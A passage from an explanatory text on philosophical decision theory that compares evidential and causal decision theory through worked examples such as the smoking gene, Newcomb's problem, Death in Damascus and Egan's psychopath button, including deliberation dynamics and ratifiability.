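According to Hájek, you can also compare probabilities while you deliberate. For example, you think you are more likely to have red wine than to have red wine followed by port. This example is weaker than it looks, because the second outcome includes the first and so couldn't be more likely, whatever your credences were. His example of two job offers is better. After you have been considering them for weeks, the dean at one university raises your salary by $10,000. It is natural to think you are now more likely to accept that offer, even though you haven't decided. A defender of the thesis could say that the raise has only made the offer better. But suppose you also have to tell your landlord today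 whether you will renew your lease. To decide, you need to estimate how likely you are to move, and you can't wait until you have finished thinking about the job. Levi could say that the job is a later choice, which you may predict while you decide about the lease. That seems right, but it means you can switch between predicting a choice and deliberating about it within an afternoon.

Rabinowicz had already described a version of the thesis that allows this, in which a person keeps her forecast in the part of her mind that assesses evidence and screens it off from the part that chooses. He didn't see why she would need to screen it off if it did no harm. Transparency gives one reason, since a forecast of what you will do doesn't answer the question of what to do.

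The hardest of Hájek's cases involves two people who face similar choices. You know a great deal about both and have credences about what each will do, but you aren't sure which of them you are. Suppose you then discover that you are the first. Liu and Price say that your credences about her disappear, at least while you are deliberating, because you can now settle what she will do by making up your mind. That reply is reasonable if you make the discovery, but suppose you only ever become 0.999 confident that you are the first person. You can still begin to deliberate, and it is hard to see why you should give up what you know about her. If you keep a credence of 0.7 that she will choose the red wine, your credence that you will choose it can hardly be far from 0.7.

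The core claim still holds in this case as an account of how you decide what to do, since you choose the wine by thinking about the wine, and the figure of 0.7 doesn't help. But the claim is false if it means that there is no such figure.

The difference matters for Levi's use of the thesis. In Newcomb's problem, someone has already predicted your choice, and such predictions are nearly always right. If you know only how often people choose as predicted, you need a probability for each prediction before you can work out how likely it is given your choice. These probabilities also give you a probability for your choice, and Levi concludes that Newcomb's problem is not a proper decision problem. The transparency of deliberation isn't enough to support that conclusion, because it allows you to have the probability as long as you don't treat it as a reason for choosing.

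## Newcomb's problem and the smoking gene

A forecast that you will fold is no reason to fold. But an act can also be evidence about something else, and that evidence is harder to set aside. A colleague who sees you order a third coffee before nine may conclude that you slept badly. Nobody would skip the coffee in order to have slept well, because skipping it can't change the night before. One of the two main theories of rational choice seems to recommend choices much like skipping the coffee, and many philosophers think it is right to do so in Newcomb's problem.

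### Two ways of taking an act as given

The engineers' formula for expected utility takes the action as given, which can mean two things. You can imagine learning that you will do it and revise your other beliefs to fit, or you can imagine doing it, hold fixed everything it wouldn't affect, and ask what would follow. You should expect a storm if you learn that a barometer's needle has dropped, but not if you imagine pushing the needle down yourself. The computer scientist Judea Pearl warns in *Causation and Decision Theory* (2021) that people who used ordinary conditional probabilities to choose actions would tamper with barometers to prevent storms and avoid the doctor to make serious illness less likely.

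Evidential decision theory treats the act as news. It weights each result by the probability of the state S given that you do A:

EU_e(A) = Σ P(S | A) × U(A and S)

Causal decision theory asks what the act would bring about. In David Lewis's version of 1981, the formula is

EU_c(A) = Σ P(K) × U(A and K)

where each K is a dependency hypothesis, a full account of how the things you care about do and don't depend on what you do now. Your choice has no influence on which hypothesis is true, so every option gets the same weights.

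An example in Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* shows what both formulas are for. A student reasons that studying is a waste of effort whether she is going to pass or fail, so she shouldn't study. Her utilities are 1 for studying and passing, −8 for studying and failing, 5 for passing without studying and −2 for failing without studying. She has forgotten that her chance of passing is 0.9 if she studies and 0.2 if she doesn't. Her expected utility is therefore 0.1 if she studies and −0.6 if she doesn't.

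The causal formula gives the same result. If studying never causes her to fail, there is a 0.2 chance that she would pass either way, a 0.1 chance that she would fail either way, and a 0.7 chance that she would pass only if she studied. Averaging over these three hypotheses gives 0.1 and −0.6. The theories agree because studying is evidence of passing only to the extent that it helps her pass.

There are other versions of causal decision theory. In a 1972 letter to Lewis, Robert Stalnaker proposed replacing P(S | A) with the probability of the conditional "if I did A, S would be the case". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains, the versions make the same recommendations when their background assumptions hold, as they do in the cases below.

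### The smoking gene

In the 1950s, when it became widely known that smokers get cancer more often than nonsmokers, tobacco companies suggested that a gene might cause both the cancer and the desire to smoke. Smoking does in fact cause cancer, but philosophers still use the story because it clearly shows how the two theories differ.

In an extreme version of the problem, the gene always causes cancer and nothing else does. You don't know whether you have the gene, so it is a hidden value. Smoking is worth +10 to you and cancer is worth −100.

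| | You have the gene | You don't |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke | −90 | +10 |
| Abstain | −100 | 0 |

Of 1,600 people like you, 800 smoke, and 640 of those have the gene. Among the 800 who abstain, 160 have it. The probability of the gene is therefore 0.8 given smoking and 0.2 given abstaining, and the evidential values are

smoking: 0.8 × (−90) + 0.2 × 10 = −70

abstaining: 0.2 × (−100) + 0.8 × 0 = −20

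By evidential reasoning you should abstain, but by causal reasoning you should smoke, because smoking is better by 10 whether or not you have the gene. If g is your credence that you have the gene, smoking is worth 10 − 100g and abstaining is worth −100g, so you can compare them without knowing g.

Act credences come back in here, though they do no damage. If your credence that you will smoke is s, then g = 0.8s + 0.2(1 − s) = 0.2 + 0.6s. Leaning towards the cigarette makes your prospects look worse, and by the time you are sure you will smoke, g has reached 0.8. But both options look worse by the same amount, and smoking stays ahead by 10. (In Death in Damascus, leaning towards an option changes which one is better.)

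The evidential advice is strange. Abstaining can't remove the gene, so you would be giving up something you enjoy to avoid bad news about yourself. If you care about not having cancer rather than about not finding out, you seem to gain nothing by abstaining.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised his problem in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. You face two boxes, a transparent one holding $1,000 and an opaque one. You may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both (two-boxing). Last night someone predicted your choice. If she predicted one-boxing, she put $1,000,000 in the opaque box, and if she predicted two-boxing, she left it empty. She is right about 99% of people who one-box and 99% of people who two-box. You want as much money as you can get, and you value every dollar equally.

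The unknown is now what another agent did, and she did it because of what she expected from you. The evidential values are

one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

In causal decision theory, let m be your credence that the opaque box contains the million. Taking only that box is worth m × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever m is.

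The conflict doesn't depend on the predictor's high accuracy. With these prizes, evidential theory recommends taking one box if she is right more than 50.05% of the time, so a friend who guesses your choices slightly better than chance could play her role.

This version gives the 99% separately for each option, so the evidential calculation can start from there. This avoids Levi's complaint that, with only a record of successful predictions, you have to assign a probability to your own choice.

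### Rich one-boxers and the fixed contents of the box

Picture 2,000 people who have already played, half of whom took one box.

| | Took one box | Took both |
|---|---|---|
| Million in the opaque box | 990 people with $1,000,000 each | 10 people with $1,001,000 each |
| Opaque box empty | 10 people with nothing | 990 people with $1,000 each |
| Average | $990,000 | $11,000 |

One-boxers compare the winnings of people who took one box with those of people who took both. The only aim is money, you can join either group, and nearly everyone who took one box got $1 million. One-boxers think a theory of how to achieve your aims needs a very good justification if it recommends taking both boxes, since people who do so reliably get $1,000 when $1 million was on offer.

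Two-boxers compare the cells within a row. In the top row, where the box was full, those who took both boxes got $1,000 more than those who took one, and the same is true in the bottom row. You are already in one of the rows, and nothing you do now will change which. Schwarz, in *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, says that the predictor gives followers of evidential theory the better options, a choice between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000. Two-boxers get a choice between nothing and $1,000. On this view, one-boxers are rich because of the options the predictor gave them, and each would have got $1,000 more by taking both boxes.

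*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* compares one-boxers to people who fly business class. Business-class passengers are richer on average than economy passengers, but buying the more expensive ticket doesn't make them rich. A one-boxer can object that a traveller already knows her bank balance when she buys the ticket, so she learns nothing about it from the purchase. For a traveller with amnesia, the purchase would be evidence that she is rich, but it still wouldn't make her rich.

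Two-boxers also argue from advice. Suppose a friend has seen inside the opaque box and will signal which choice would leave you with more money. She will signal "both" whether the box is full or empty. You know this in advance, so it seems you should take both boxes without waiting for her signal. Ordinarily you have to act on incomplete information because you can't tell which option is best given all the facts. Here you can tell that taking both is best, but evidential theory recommends taking only the opaque box.

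Evidential theory can even tell you to pay to avoid information. Suppose the predictor will open the opaque box before you choose unless you pay her $100,000, and that she has predicted what you will do, including whether you pay, as accurately as before. If you see the contents, even evidential theory tells you to take both boxes, since your choice no longer gives you evidence about what is inside. Refusing to pay is therefore worth about $11,000, while paying and then taking only the opaque box, without looking, is worth $990,000 − $100,000 = $890,000. In the card game, a look at your opponent's card was worth up to a third of a chip, and it is hard to see why you should pay to avoid a free look when the contents of the box can't change.

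One-boxers reply that although the friend's advice is correct about every box, people who follow it nearly always find the box empty and stay poor. Similarly, the people who refuse to pay to avoid the free look are mostly people who get $1,000. Two-boxers also concede that if you had known about the problem before the prediction, then according to causal theory you should have turned yourself into a person who takes one box, because that change would have caused the predictor to put the million in. The theory therefore implies that you should have acquired a habit that it would be irrational to act on. Two-boxers answer that you can benefit from making yourself irrational when somebody rewards irrationality, but that this doesn't make the irrational act rational. Their answer is coherent, but it means that the rational person may have good reason to envy the irrational one.

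Making the predictor infallible strengthens the case for taking one box. The only possible results are then $1 million for taking one box and $1,000 for taking both, and some philosophers think that settles the question. Howard Sobel disagreed. He argued that someone who takes one box is certain to get $1 million, but would still have got $1,001,000 by taking both. This compares the actual result with one that an infallible predictor makes impossible. Whether such a comparison should guide a choice is the same question that divides one-boxers and two-boxers in the original problem.

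The record of past winnings isn't enough to decide whether to take one box or two, because the smoking gene case has a similar record. Four out of five smokers get cancer, compared with one in five abstainers. Anyone who takes one box because one-boxers have done better should also give up smoking because abstainers do better, or explain how the cases differ. Evidential theorists use the tickle defence to explain why smoking is different, but this defence has awkward consequences for Newcomb's problem.

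### Cutting the arrows into the act

Causal models give a precise form to the idea that your choice leaves the gene alone. Such a model is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, together with probabilities. In the smoking case one arrow runs from the gene to smoking and another from the gene to cancer. The probability of any combination is

P(gene) × P(smoking | gene) × P(cancer | gene)

An intervention sets the value of one variable from outside and deletes every arrow that leads into it. Pearl writes do(smoke) for an intervention that makes you smoke. It removes the middle factor from the formula and leaves the others unchanged. Randomised experiments work like this. If you assigned the 1,600 people to smoke or abstain by tossing coins, about 400 of the 800 smokers and 400 of the 800 abstainers would have the gene. So P(gene | do(smoke)) is 0.5, whereas P(gene | smoke) is 0.8. With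 the arrow deleted, smoking is worth −40 and abstaining −50.

In a causal diagram of Newcomb's problem, one arrow runs from your disposition to the prediction and another from your disposition to your choice. If you cut the arrow into the choice, the million is equally likely whichever option you take, so taking both boxes has an expected payoff $1,000 higher.

Glymour and Meek argued in *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994) that much of the quarrel between causal and evidential decision theorists is misplaced, because both could use the evidential formula. In a passage quoted in Stern's *Decision and Intervention*, they say that the causal theorist thinks an intervention occurs when someone decides, while the evidential theorist does not, and that the two need not disagree about any principle of rationality.

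An onlooker should keep the arrow from gene to smoking, because it makes a person's smoking evidence that they have the gene. Suppose an insurer sells policies that pay 100 if the buyer gets cancer, and a smoker's policy costs it 80 on average. If the insurer treated each customer's smoking as an intervention, it would charge 50 and lose an average of 30 on each smoker.

Choosing is a different task from predicting. Whichever option you take, you will have the same genes, so you should hold them constant when you compare your options. If you use 0.8 for one option and 0.2 for the other, you are comparing a typical smoker with a typical abstainer, and putting down a cigarette can't turn you from one into the other. This is the best justification for the cut, and it rests on the question you are asking rather than on any special ignorance or power. An evidential theorist will reply that you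 don't know which kind of person you are and that your choice is evidence about it. That is true, but getting this evidence doesn't change which genes you have.

The cut also applies only while you are comparing the options. Suppose you have no other information about your genes, you decide to smoke, and the insurer then offers you a policy for 60. You should buy it, because it is now worth 80 to you. Causal decision theory forbids you to count the evidence your act provides for or against the act itself, but it lets you use that evidence, as the insurer does, to form beliefs and to make later choices that depend on them.

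Some philosophers have wanted a stronger justification. One candidate is Joyce's view that a free agent needn't fit her beliefs about her own acts to her earlier evidence. Christopher Hitchcock has suggested that an agent should pretend her act is free of causal influence. This is a pretence because the act may well not be an intervention in the literal sense of the causal models. In *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*, Schwarz imagines that your disposition fully determines whether you take one box or two, and that the predictor makes mistakes only because she reads it imperfectly. Nothing from outside then affects your choice, so you perform no intervention, but you still have to choose, as would a robot in your place. If random electrical fluctuations in your muscles sometimes moved your hand, they would count as interventions in the technical sense, although you would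 have no control over them.

Schwarz takes a further objection from Stern. Say you are split evenly between two theories about people like you. On one, the chance of a free choice to smoke is 0.9 and the chance of cancer is also 0.9. On the other, both chances are 0.1. Each theory treats the choice and the cancer as independent. But if you freely choose to smoke, your credence in the first theory should rise from 0.5 to 0.9, and your credence that you will get cancer from 0.5 to

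0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

Even after you cut the arrow, the act is still bad news, so the evidential formula still tells you to abstain. You can fix this by calculating the value of each option within each theory and then averaging, using the 0.5 probability you gave each theory before the choice. This is the causal formula, with the two theories as the dependency hypotheses. Schwarz points out that once you use it, you no longer need interventions.

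So the cut is best understood as a way of supposing an act, not as a belief that the act has no causes. In *Intervening is Imaging is Conditioning*, Huber gives this reading some mathematical support by proving that in causal models without loops, the probabilities after an intervention are the ones you get by imaging. Imaging moves the probability of every possible world where you don't perform the act to nearby worlds where you do. You can imagine those nearby worlds even if your acts have causes.

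The recommendation also depends on where in the diagram you cut. In 2012, Wolfgang Spohn, who doubted that a deliberating agent has credences about its own acts, modeled Newcomb's problem with the decision separate from its execution. He argued that in this model even causal decision theory recommends taking one box.

### The tickle defence

Ellery Eells argued in the early 1980s that evidential theory, properly applied, recommends smoking. The gene makes you smoke only by giving you an urge, which you can feel before you decide. Once you have taken the urge into account, smoking gives you no further evidence about whether you have the gene.

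For example, suppose half of the 1,600 people have the urge. Of those with the urge, 90% have the gene and 7 in 8 smoke. Of those without the urge, 10% have the gene and 1 in 8 smoke.

| | Smokers | Smokers with the gene | Abstainers | Abstainers with the gene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urge | 700 | 630 | 100 | 90 |
| No urge | 100 | 10 | 700 | 70 |
| Everyone | 800 | 640 | 800 | 160 |

The bottom row gives the familiar 0.8 and 0.2. But if you know that you have the urge, the top row applies, and the probability of the gene is 0.9 whether you smoke or abstain. The evidential value is then −80 for smoking and −90 for abstaining. Once you know about the urge, whether you smoke gives you no further information about the gene. Statisticians call this screening off, and say that the urge screens off smoking from the gene.

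Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, sets out Eells's more general argument. Let T be a complete description of your beliefs and desires, C the common cause and A the act. If C can affect A only through your beliefs and desires, then

P(A | T and C) = P(A | T and not C)

If you know T, you can drop it from the formula, which leaves P(A | C) = P(A | not C). Independence is symmetric, so P(C | A) = P(C | not A), and the act is no evidence of its cause. Philosophers call T a metatickle because it may be less obvious than an itch for a cigarette.

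The defence also explains part of the difference between you and an onlooker without mentioning choice. The insurer learns about your genes from your smoking because it can't detect your urge. A doctor with a machine that detected the urge would learn nothing more from your smoking, even though she isn't the one deciding. If all agents knew themselves this well, the smoking gene would neither be an objection to evidential theory nor a test between the two theories. This fits with Paul Horwich's argument in *Decision Theory in Light of Newcomb's Problem* that our intuitions about familiar decisions don't settle which theory is right.

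With these figures, you have to know yourself very well for evidential theory to favor smoking. Suppose you think you feel the urge, but people misread themselves at random one time in twenty. Some people who report the urge don't have it, and they mostly abstain. Among people who report the urge, the probability of the gene is 0.89 for smokers and 0.68 for abstainers. The expected value is then about −79 for smoking and −68 for abstaining, so evidential theory favors abstaining. If the error rate falls to one in a hundred, the probabilities are 0.90 and 0.85, and the theory favors smoking.

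That result is uncomfortable because smoking is harmless in either case, so whether you smoke shouldn't depend on how reliable your introspection is. Lewis made the related objection that some agents don't know their own beliefs and desires, or don't choose by them, and that a theory of rational choice should yield good advice for them too. Sobel went further, objecting that even when evidential theory gives the right answer, it does so for the wrong reason. On that theory, a smoker who knows her urge perfectly may smoke because it would bring no bad news, when the relevant fact is that it would do no harm.

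In Newcomb's problem, almost any correlation that remains after introspection is enough to favor one-boxing. Two-boxing has the higher evidential value only if one-boxing raises the probability of the million by less than 0.001. Smoking, by comparison, has the higher evidential value as long as it raises the probability of the gene by less than 0.1 relative to abstaining. Suppose careful introspection lowered the probability of the million given one-boxing from 0.99 to 0.502, and raised its probability given two-boxing from 0.01 to 0.500. One box would still be worth $502,000 and both boxes $501,000.

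Eells thought that if your beliefs and desires produce both your choice and the prediction, and you know what they are, your choice gives you no further evidence about the prediction, so evidential theory recommends taking both boxes. Horwich replied that you may know what you believe and want without knowing how your mind turns them into a choice. You might doubt, for instance, that you really choose by maximising expected utility. Your choice would then be evidence about that process, which the predictor may already have understood.

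Later versions of the defence let the agent's self-knowledge grow during deliberation. In Brian Skyrms's model, an agent repeatedly calculates which option looks better, moves her act credences towards it, and uses the new credences as information. This doesn't rescue the defence, because according to Khan, an evidential agent who begins undecided ends up most likely to take one box, with some probability of taking both. Simon Huttegger changed the model so that the probability of the million given one-boxing and its probability given two-boxing move towards each other as deliberation goes on, whatever the agent is leaning towards. Once they meet, evidential theory recommends taking both boxes. This result depends almost entirely on the assumption that the probabilities converge, and Huttegger doesn't claim that deliberation always satisfies it. It can fail when the agent believes that the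 predictor knows more about how she decides than she does.

A predictor who is right 99% of the time about people who can't easily predict themselves probably notices something about them that they miss. If she let you read the notes she used last night, and you could follow them to her prediction, your choice would give you no further evidence about what is in the opaque box, and you should take both boxes according to evidential decision theory. Without the notes, you may have missed something she saw, so your choice could still be evidence about the opaque box. On the evidential view, that possibility far outweighs the $1,000 in the transparent box.

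## Death in Damascus

Becoming surer that you will smoke makes both smoking and abstaining look worse by the same amount, so it doesn't change which is better. In some other problems, becoming surer of what you will do does change which option is better. Gibbard and Harper introduced the best-known of these problems in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1978), adapting an old story that Somerset Maugham had used in a play.

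A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised, then says he will come for the man tomorrow. That night the terrified man buys a camel and rides to Aleppo, and the next day Death knocks on his door there. The man says he thought Death would be looking for him in Damascus. Death replies that he was surprised to see him in Damascus because he knew their appointment was in Aleppo.

Gibbard and Harper turned the story into a decision problem by giving Death an appointment book. Somebody fills it in weeks ahead, using highly reliable predictions of where people will be, and you die if and only if you are in the city the book lists for you. Suppose you know all this and have just met Death in Damascus. You can stay or ride to Aleppo. You can't see your entry in the book, just as you can't see inside Newcomb's opaque box, and your best evidence about it is what you are about to do.

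### Leaning one way, then the other

Say that escape is worth 10, death is worth 0 and the journey to Aleppo costs 1, the payoffs that Khan uses.

| | Appointment in Damascus | Appointment in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | 10 |
| Go to Aleppo | 9 | −1 |

In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes was better in each column. Here each city is better in one column, so a causal decision theorist needs a credence about the appointment. Suppose for now that the predictions are never wrong, and let x be your act credence for going to Aleppo. Then x is also your credence that the appointment is in Aleppo, and

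value of Aleppo = 10(1 − x) − 1 = 9 − 10x

value of Damascus = 10x

Aleppo minus Damascus = 9 − 20x

If you expect to stay, with x at 0.1, Aleppo is worth 8 and Damascus 1, so you should go. But if that conclusion raises x to 0.9, Aleppo is worth 0 and Damascus 9, so you should stay. Philosophers call this decision instability: each city becomes worth less as you become more confident that you will choose it. The two are equal at x = 0.45, where each is worth 4.5. Your act credence can therefore change which option is better, whereas in the card game it could change only the size of calling's advantage.

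The case is easier for an evidential decision theorist. If you stay, you should expect the appointment to be in Damascus, so staying is worth 0. If you go, you should expect it to be in Aleppo, so going is worth −1 because of the fare. On this view, you should stay.

The causal theorist is in difficulty even if the predictions are imperfect. If they are right 99% of the time about people who stay and people who go, your credence that the appointment is in Aleppo is 0.01 + 0.98x, and the two cities are equally good choices at about x = 0.449. At 75% accuracy they are equally good at x = 0.40. Below 55% the instability disappears, because even someone certain to stay would think it more than 45% likely that the appointment was in Aleppo, so the journey would never be worth making. The difficulty therefore requires a more accurate predictor than Newcomb's problem does, where one barely better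 than a coin is enough.

### Decisions you would take back

In the early 1980s Richard Jeffrey proposed a test that an evidential decision theorist could add to the usual calculation. Under this test, you judge your options by the beliefs you would have after deciding, instead of the ones you have now. An option is ratifiable if, supposing you have decided on it, no other option looks better.

Jeffrey had Newcomb's problem in mind. If you have decided to take one box, you are almost sure that the million is there, but taking both boxes would still bring you $1,000 more, so your decision is not ratifiable. If you have decided to take both, you are almost sure that the opaque box is empty, and taking both is still better by $1,000, so that decision is ratifiable. An evidential theorist who accepts only ratifiable options therefore takes both boxes. The test compares different acts following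 the same decision, which makes sense only if someone can decide to do one thing and do another, as when a player decides to call but knocks the chip to the floor.

In Damascus, neither option is ratifiable. If you have decided to stay, staying is worth 0 and going is worth 9. If you have decided to go, going is worth −1 and staying is worth 10. Khan reports that Gibbard and Harper accepted this result and thought that instability was the correct answer. But you will be in one city or the other tomorrow, and a rule that forbids both doesn't help you choose. A weaker rule, which forbids an unratifiable option only when a ratifiable one is available, doesn't help either, because it permits both cities.

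### Changing your mind by degrees

So far the traveller has jumped from one near-certainty to the other. In Skyrms's model of deliberation, mentioned earlier with the tickle defence, the agent's confidence shifts a little at a time. His fullest account is *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation* (1990). One version of the procedure goes as follows.

1. Use your present x to work out what each option is worth.
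2. Average the two values, giving Aleppo the weight x and Damascus the weight 1 − x. This is what your present state of indecision is worth.
3. Find the amount by which each option beats the average. If an option is below the average, the amount is zero.
4. Calculate the new x with the formula below.
5. Treat the new x as evidence about the appointment, and start again.

new x = (kx + the amount by which Aleppo beats the average) / (k + the sum of both amounts)

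The constant k sets how cautiously you adjust x. With k = 20 and a start at x = 0.20, Aleppo is worth 7, Damascus is worth 2 and the average is 3. Aleppo is 4 above the average, so the new x is (20 × 0.20 + 4)/(20 + 4) = 8/24, or about 0.33. The next adjustments are smaller.

| Step | x | Aleppo | Damascus | Average | Aleppo above average | New x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 7.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 0.33 |
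| 2 | 0.33 | 5.7 | 3.3 | 4.1 | 1.6 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 5.2 | 3.8 | 4.3 | 0.8 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 4.9 | 4.1 | 4.4 | 0.5 | 0.42 |

Someone who starts at 0.80 moves down instead, to about 0.63 and then 0.56. Both approach 0.45, where neither city beats the average and the formula leaves x unchanged. This is a deliberational equilibrium, a set of act credences that further deliberation gives no reason to change.

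Whether the traveller reaches the equilibrium depends on k. *Deliberation Dynamics* (2008), a simulator on Schwarz's website, applies this formula to Death in Damascus, among other examples, and suggests a larger k to users who don't reach an equilibrium. With k = 1, the traveller who starts at 0.20 moves to 0.84, then to 0.11, and eventually alternates between about 0.10 and 0.88 without settling. The equilibrium is still at 0.45, but she overshoots it each time.

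Far more complicated problems also have equilibria. Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, points out that Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees at least one if there are finitely many options and states, and small changes in your credences produce only small changes in the revised ones. The second condition fails if Death reads your mind and goes to Aleppo when x is above one half, and to Damascus otherwise. You should then go to Aleppo if x is at or below one half and stay in Damascus if it is above, so no value of x is an equilibrium. Arntzenius thinks we can ignore such predictors, because the laws of physics are plausibly continuous and nothing that obeys them could respond so abruptly.

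Skyrms's procedure also connects decisions with games. *Dynamic Deliberation* explains that he supposed every player knows the others' starting points and rules of revision, and so can follow their deliberations. All the players are then at a deliberational equilibrium exactly when their strategies form a Nash equilibrium, the kind of solution that Kuhn found for his card game. The probabilities change if Death becomes a player who has no book and simply wants to be in the same city as you. He is indifferent between the cities only if you are equally likely to be in each, and you are indifferent only if he is in Aleppo with probability 0.45. In the original problem, your probability of being in Aleppo is also 0.45, because his movements copy yours.

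### Stuck at 0.45

At equilibrium, the traveller believes she will be in one city with probability 0.45 and in the other with probability 0.55, but she still has to choose where to be tomorrow. The equilibrium is a state of belief, and she can't carry it out as she could a decision, because being 45% likely to go is not one of her options.

She could decide by tossing a fair coin, if she had one whose toss the keeper of the book couldn't foresee. The toss would have an expected value of 4.5 whichever city he had written down. She would have equal chances of getting 9 or 0 if the appointment is in Damascus, and of getting −1 or 10 if it is in Aleppo. But tossing the coin is a new option with new consequences, and most people who face a hard choice have no such coin, or face someone who can predict its use.

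Joyce, who defends act credences, argues that a rational agent should still deliberate until she reaches equilibrium. In *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, Huttegger (2023) describes Joyce's premise as a requirement of full information: you should choose from the best-informed state of mind you can reach. At x = 0.20, Aleppo is ahead by 7 to 2. But from that calculation you learn that you are more likely to go to Aleppo than you thought, which is evidence about the appointment. If you left for Aleppo because of the first calculation, you would be ignoring evidence you already had. At 0.45, you learn nothing new from the calculation. According to Khan, Joyce holds that every option is then permissible, since all are worth the same, and that a traveller with a chance device should use it, because the mixed act is the only one she could choose without wanting to change her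 mind.

This is a good argument against stopping at 0.20, but it less clearly justifies either journey from 0.45. Suppose she simply picks Aleppo. As soon as she notices her choice, x rises towards 1, and Damascus looks better by 11. If the ride is long enough for her to think about this, she will turn round.

Arntzenius starts from a maxim that he names after Edith Piaf: a rational person should not be able to foresee that she will regret her decisions. A traveller who decides hastily in Damascus violates it whether she stays or leaves. His remedy is the equilibrium, but he doesn't want the traveller to use a chance device to choose. On his view, making a mixed decision is simply having certain credences about your acts when deliberation ends. Decision theory then assesses those credences and not the acts, which he calls "odd, to say the least". He also treats the step-by-step model as a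 dispensable aid, since an ideally rational person would have the right credences, and so be at equilibrium, from the start.

His traveller avoids regretting a decision only because she never decides to go or to stay. She can still foresee that she will regret being in whichever city she ends up in.

In a reply to a comment on his post about dynamic consistency, Schwarz distinguishes choosing an act from performing it. Choosing means forming an intention, and you can't rationally choose an option that isn't ratifiable. So if no option is ratifiable, you must stay undecided. But indecision isn't one of your options either, and something has to end it. Perhaps an unconscious process selects one of the acts, and you find yourself performing it without having chosen it. This seems the most accurate description of the traveller at 0.45, but it doesn't help her decide what to do.

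The value of 4.5 comes from averaging over the two possible appointments while holding each fixed, as causal decision theory requires. It is not the average result the traveller should expect. If the book is right 99% of the time, ten of every 1,000 people who stay in Damascus survive, and the average result is 0.1. Ten of every 1,000 who go to Aleppo also survive, and the average is −0.9. The traveller can work this out, so she can believe that each option is worth 4.5 and still be nearly certain that she will be dead by tomorrow night. An evidential theorist will ask why, in that case, she is considering paying to go to Aleppo.

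### The psychopath button

In 2007, Andy Egan published a set of cases that many philosophers regard as counterexamples to causal decision theory. In the best known, which Arntzenius retells, Johnny can press a button that kills every psychopath. He would like to press it, but not if it would kill him.

| | Johnny is a psychopath | He isn't |
|---|---|---|
| Press | −100 | 10 |
| Don't press | 0 | 0 |

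Johnny thinks there is only a 1% chance that he is a psychopath, so pressing is worth 0.01 × (−100) + 0.99 × 10 = 8.9. But he also thinks that nine out of ten people who would press such a button are psychopaths, and that nobody who wouldn't press it is. Once he is sure that he will press it, pressing is worth 0.9 × (−100) + 0.1 × 10 = −89.

Egan thinks Johnny shouldn't press. Causal decision theory, applied once to Johnny's initial credences, recommends pressing. Deliberation brings him closer to Egan's view, because the more inclined he becomes to press, the less attractive pressing looks. His credences settle at 1/11 that he is a psychopath and about 0.10 that he will press, where the two options are worth the same. (Arntzenius gives slightly lower figures, at which pressing would still be worth 1 more than not pressing.) Anyone who thinks Johnny plainly shouldn't press will find indifference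 between the options too weak.

The same complaint applies in Damascus if the journey is expensive. If the fare rises to 8, the cities are equally good at x = 0.10, where each is worth 1. The fare is now most of what the traveller's life is worth to her, and Death will almost certainly be in Aleppo when she arrives. Staying seems obviously right. A causal theorist can answer that a traveller at x = 0.10 thinks it 90% likely that Death is coming to Damascus, and that paying a high fare to leave is not absurd given that belief. The reply is fair, but she holds the belief only because she expects to stay, and she would lose it if she left.

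Philosophers disagree about what these cases show. Wedgwood, in *Gandalf's Solution to the Newcomb Problem*, finds Egan's examples compelling and outlines a new theory that accommodates them while staying as close as possible to causal decision theory. Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, applies Skyrms's dynamics to the same problems and concludes that instability is fascinating but not a difficulty for causal decision theory. Bales (2020) argues that Egan's objection fails if our options are intentions. *Causal Decision Theory is Safe from Psychopaths* goes further and defends following the causal theory even in the button case. Those who favour equilibrium also disagree. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, argues that Arntzenius's version miscalculates expected utilities in many of the cases it was meant for, and tentatively prefers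 Joyce's.

In a case raised in the comments on Schwarz's post, you choose one of three boxes, A, B or C, and can then pay $60 to exchange it for the next one in the cycle. A reliable predictor has left the box you will end up with empty, put $100 in the one after it, and put a bill for $100 in the remaining one. Suppose you hold A, and your credence that you will keep it is s. If the predictor expected you to keep A, then A is empty and B holds $100. If the predictor expected you to switch, then A holds the bill and B is empty. Keeping A is therefore worth 100s − 100, and switching is worth 100s − 60. Switching is better by $40 whatever s is, so a causal theorist pays $60 and receives an empty box. She could have foreseen this, and keeping A would also have left her with an empty box, but without paying $60.

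Schwarz found the case worrying. He replied that it depends on the predictor foreseeing how your initial indecision ends. If she can't, her three possible predictions are equally likely, and you should keep the box you have.

One response to this instability is to look for a theory whose recommendations don't change as you make up your mind. *Cheating Death in Damascus* uses the instability to argue for functional decision theory, on which you choose as if you were settling the result of every process that works out what you will do, including the prediction in the book. Death will then be wherever you go, so you should stay and save the fare, as evidential decision theory also recommends. *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability*, however, traces the instability to Savage's principle that if you would prefer an option on learning that some event had happened, and would also prefer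 it on learning that the event hadn't, you should prefer it now. If this diagnosis is right, a stable theory has to give up a principle that many people find more obvious than any verdict about Damascus.

### Self-knowledge in Damascus

Khan asks whether Huttegger's version of the tickle defence, in which an agent's choice gradually stops being evidence as she deliberates, also works in Death in Damascus.

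Let u be the probability that the appointment is in Aleppo given that you stay, and v its probability given that you go. The evidential values are

staying: 10u

going: 9(1 − v) − v = 9 − 10v

Going is therefore better when u + v is below 0.9, and staying is better when it is above 0.9. If the book is right 99% of the time about everyone, u is 0.01 and v is 0.99, so the sum is 1 and you lean towards staying.

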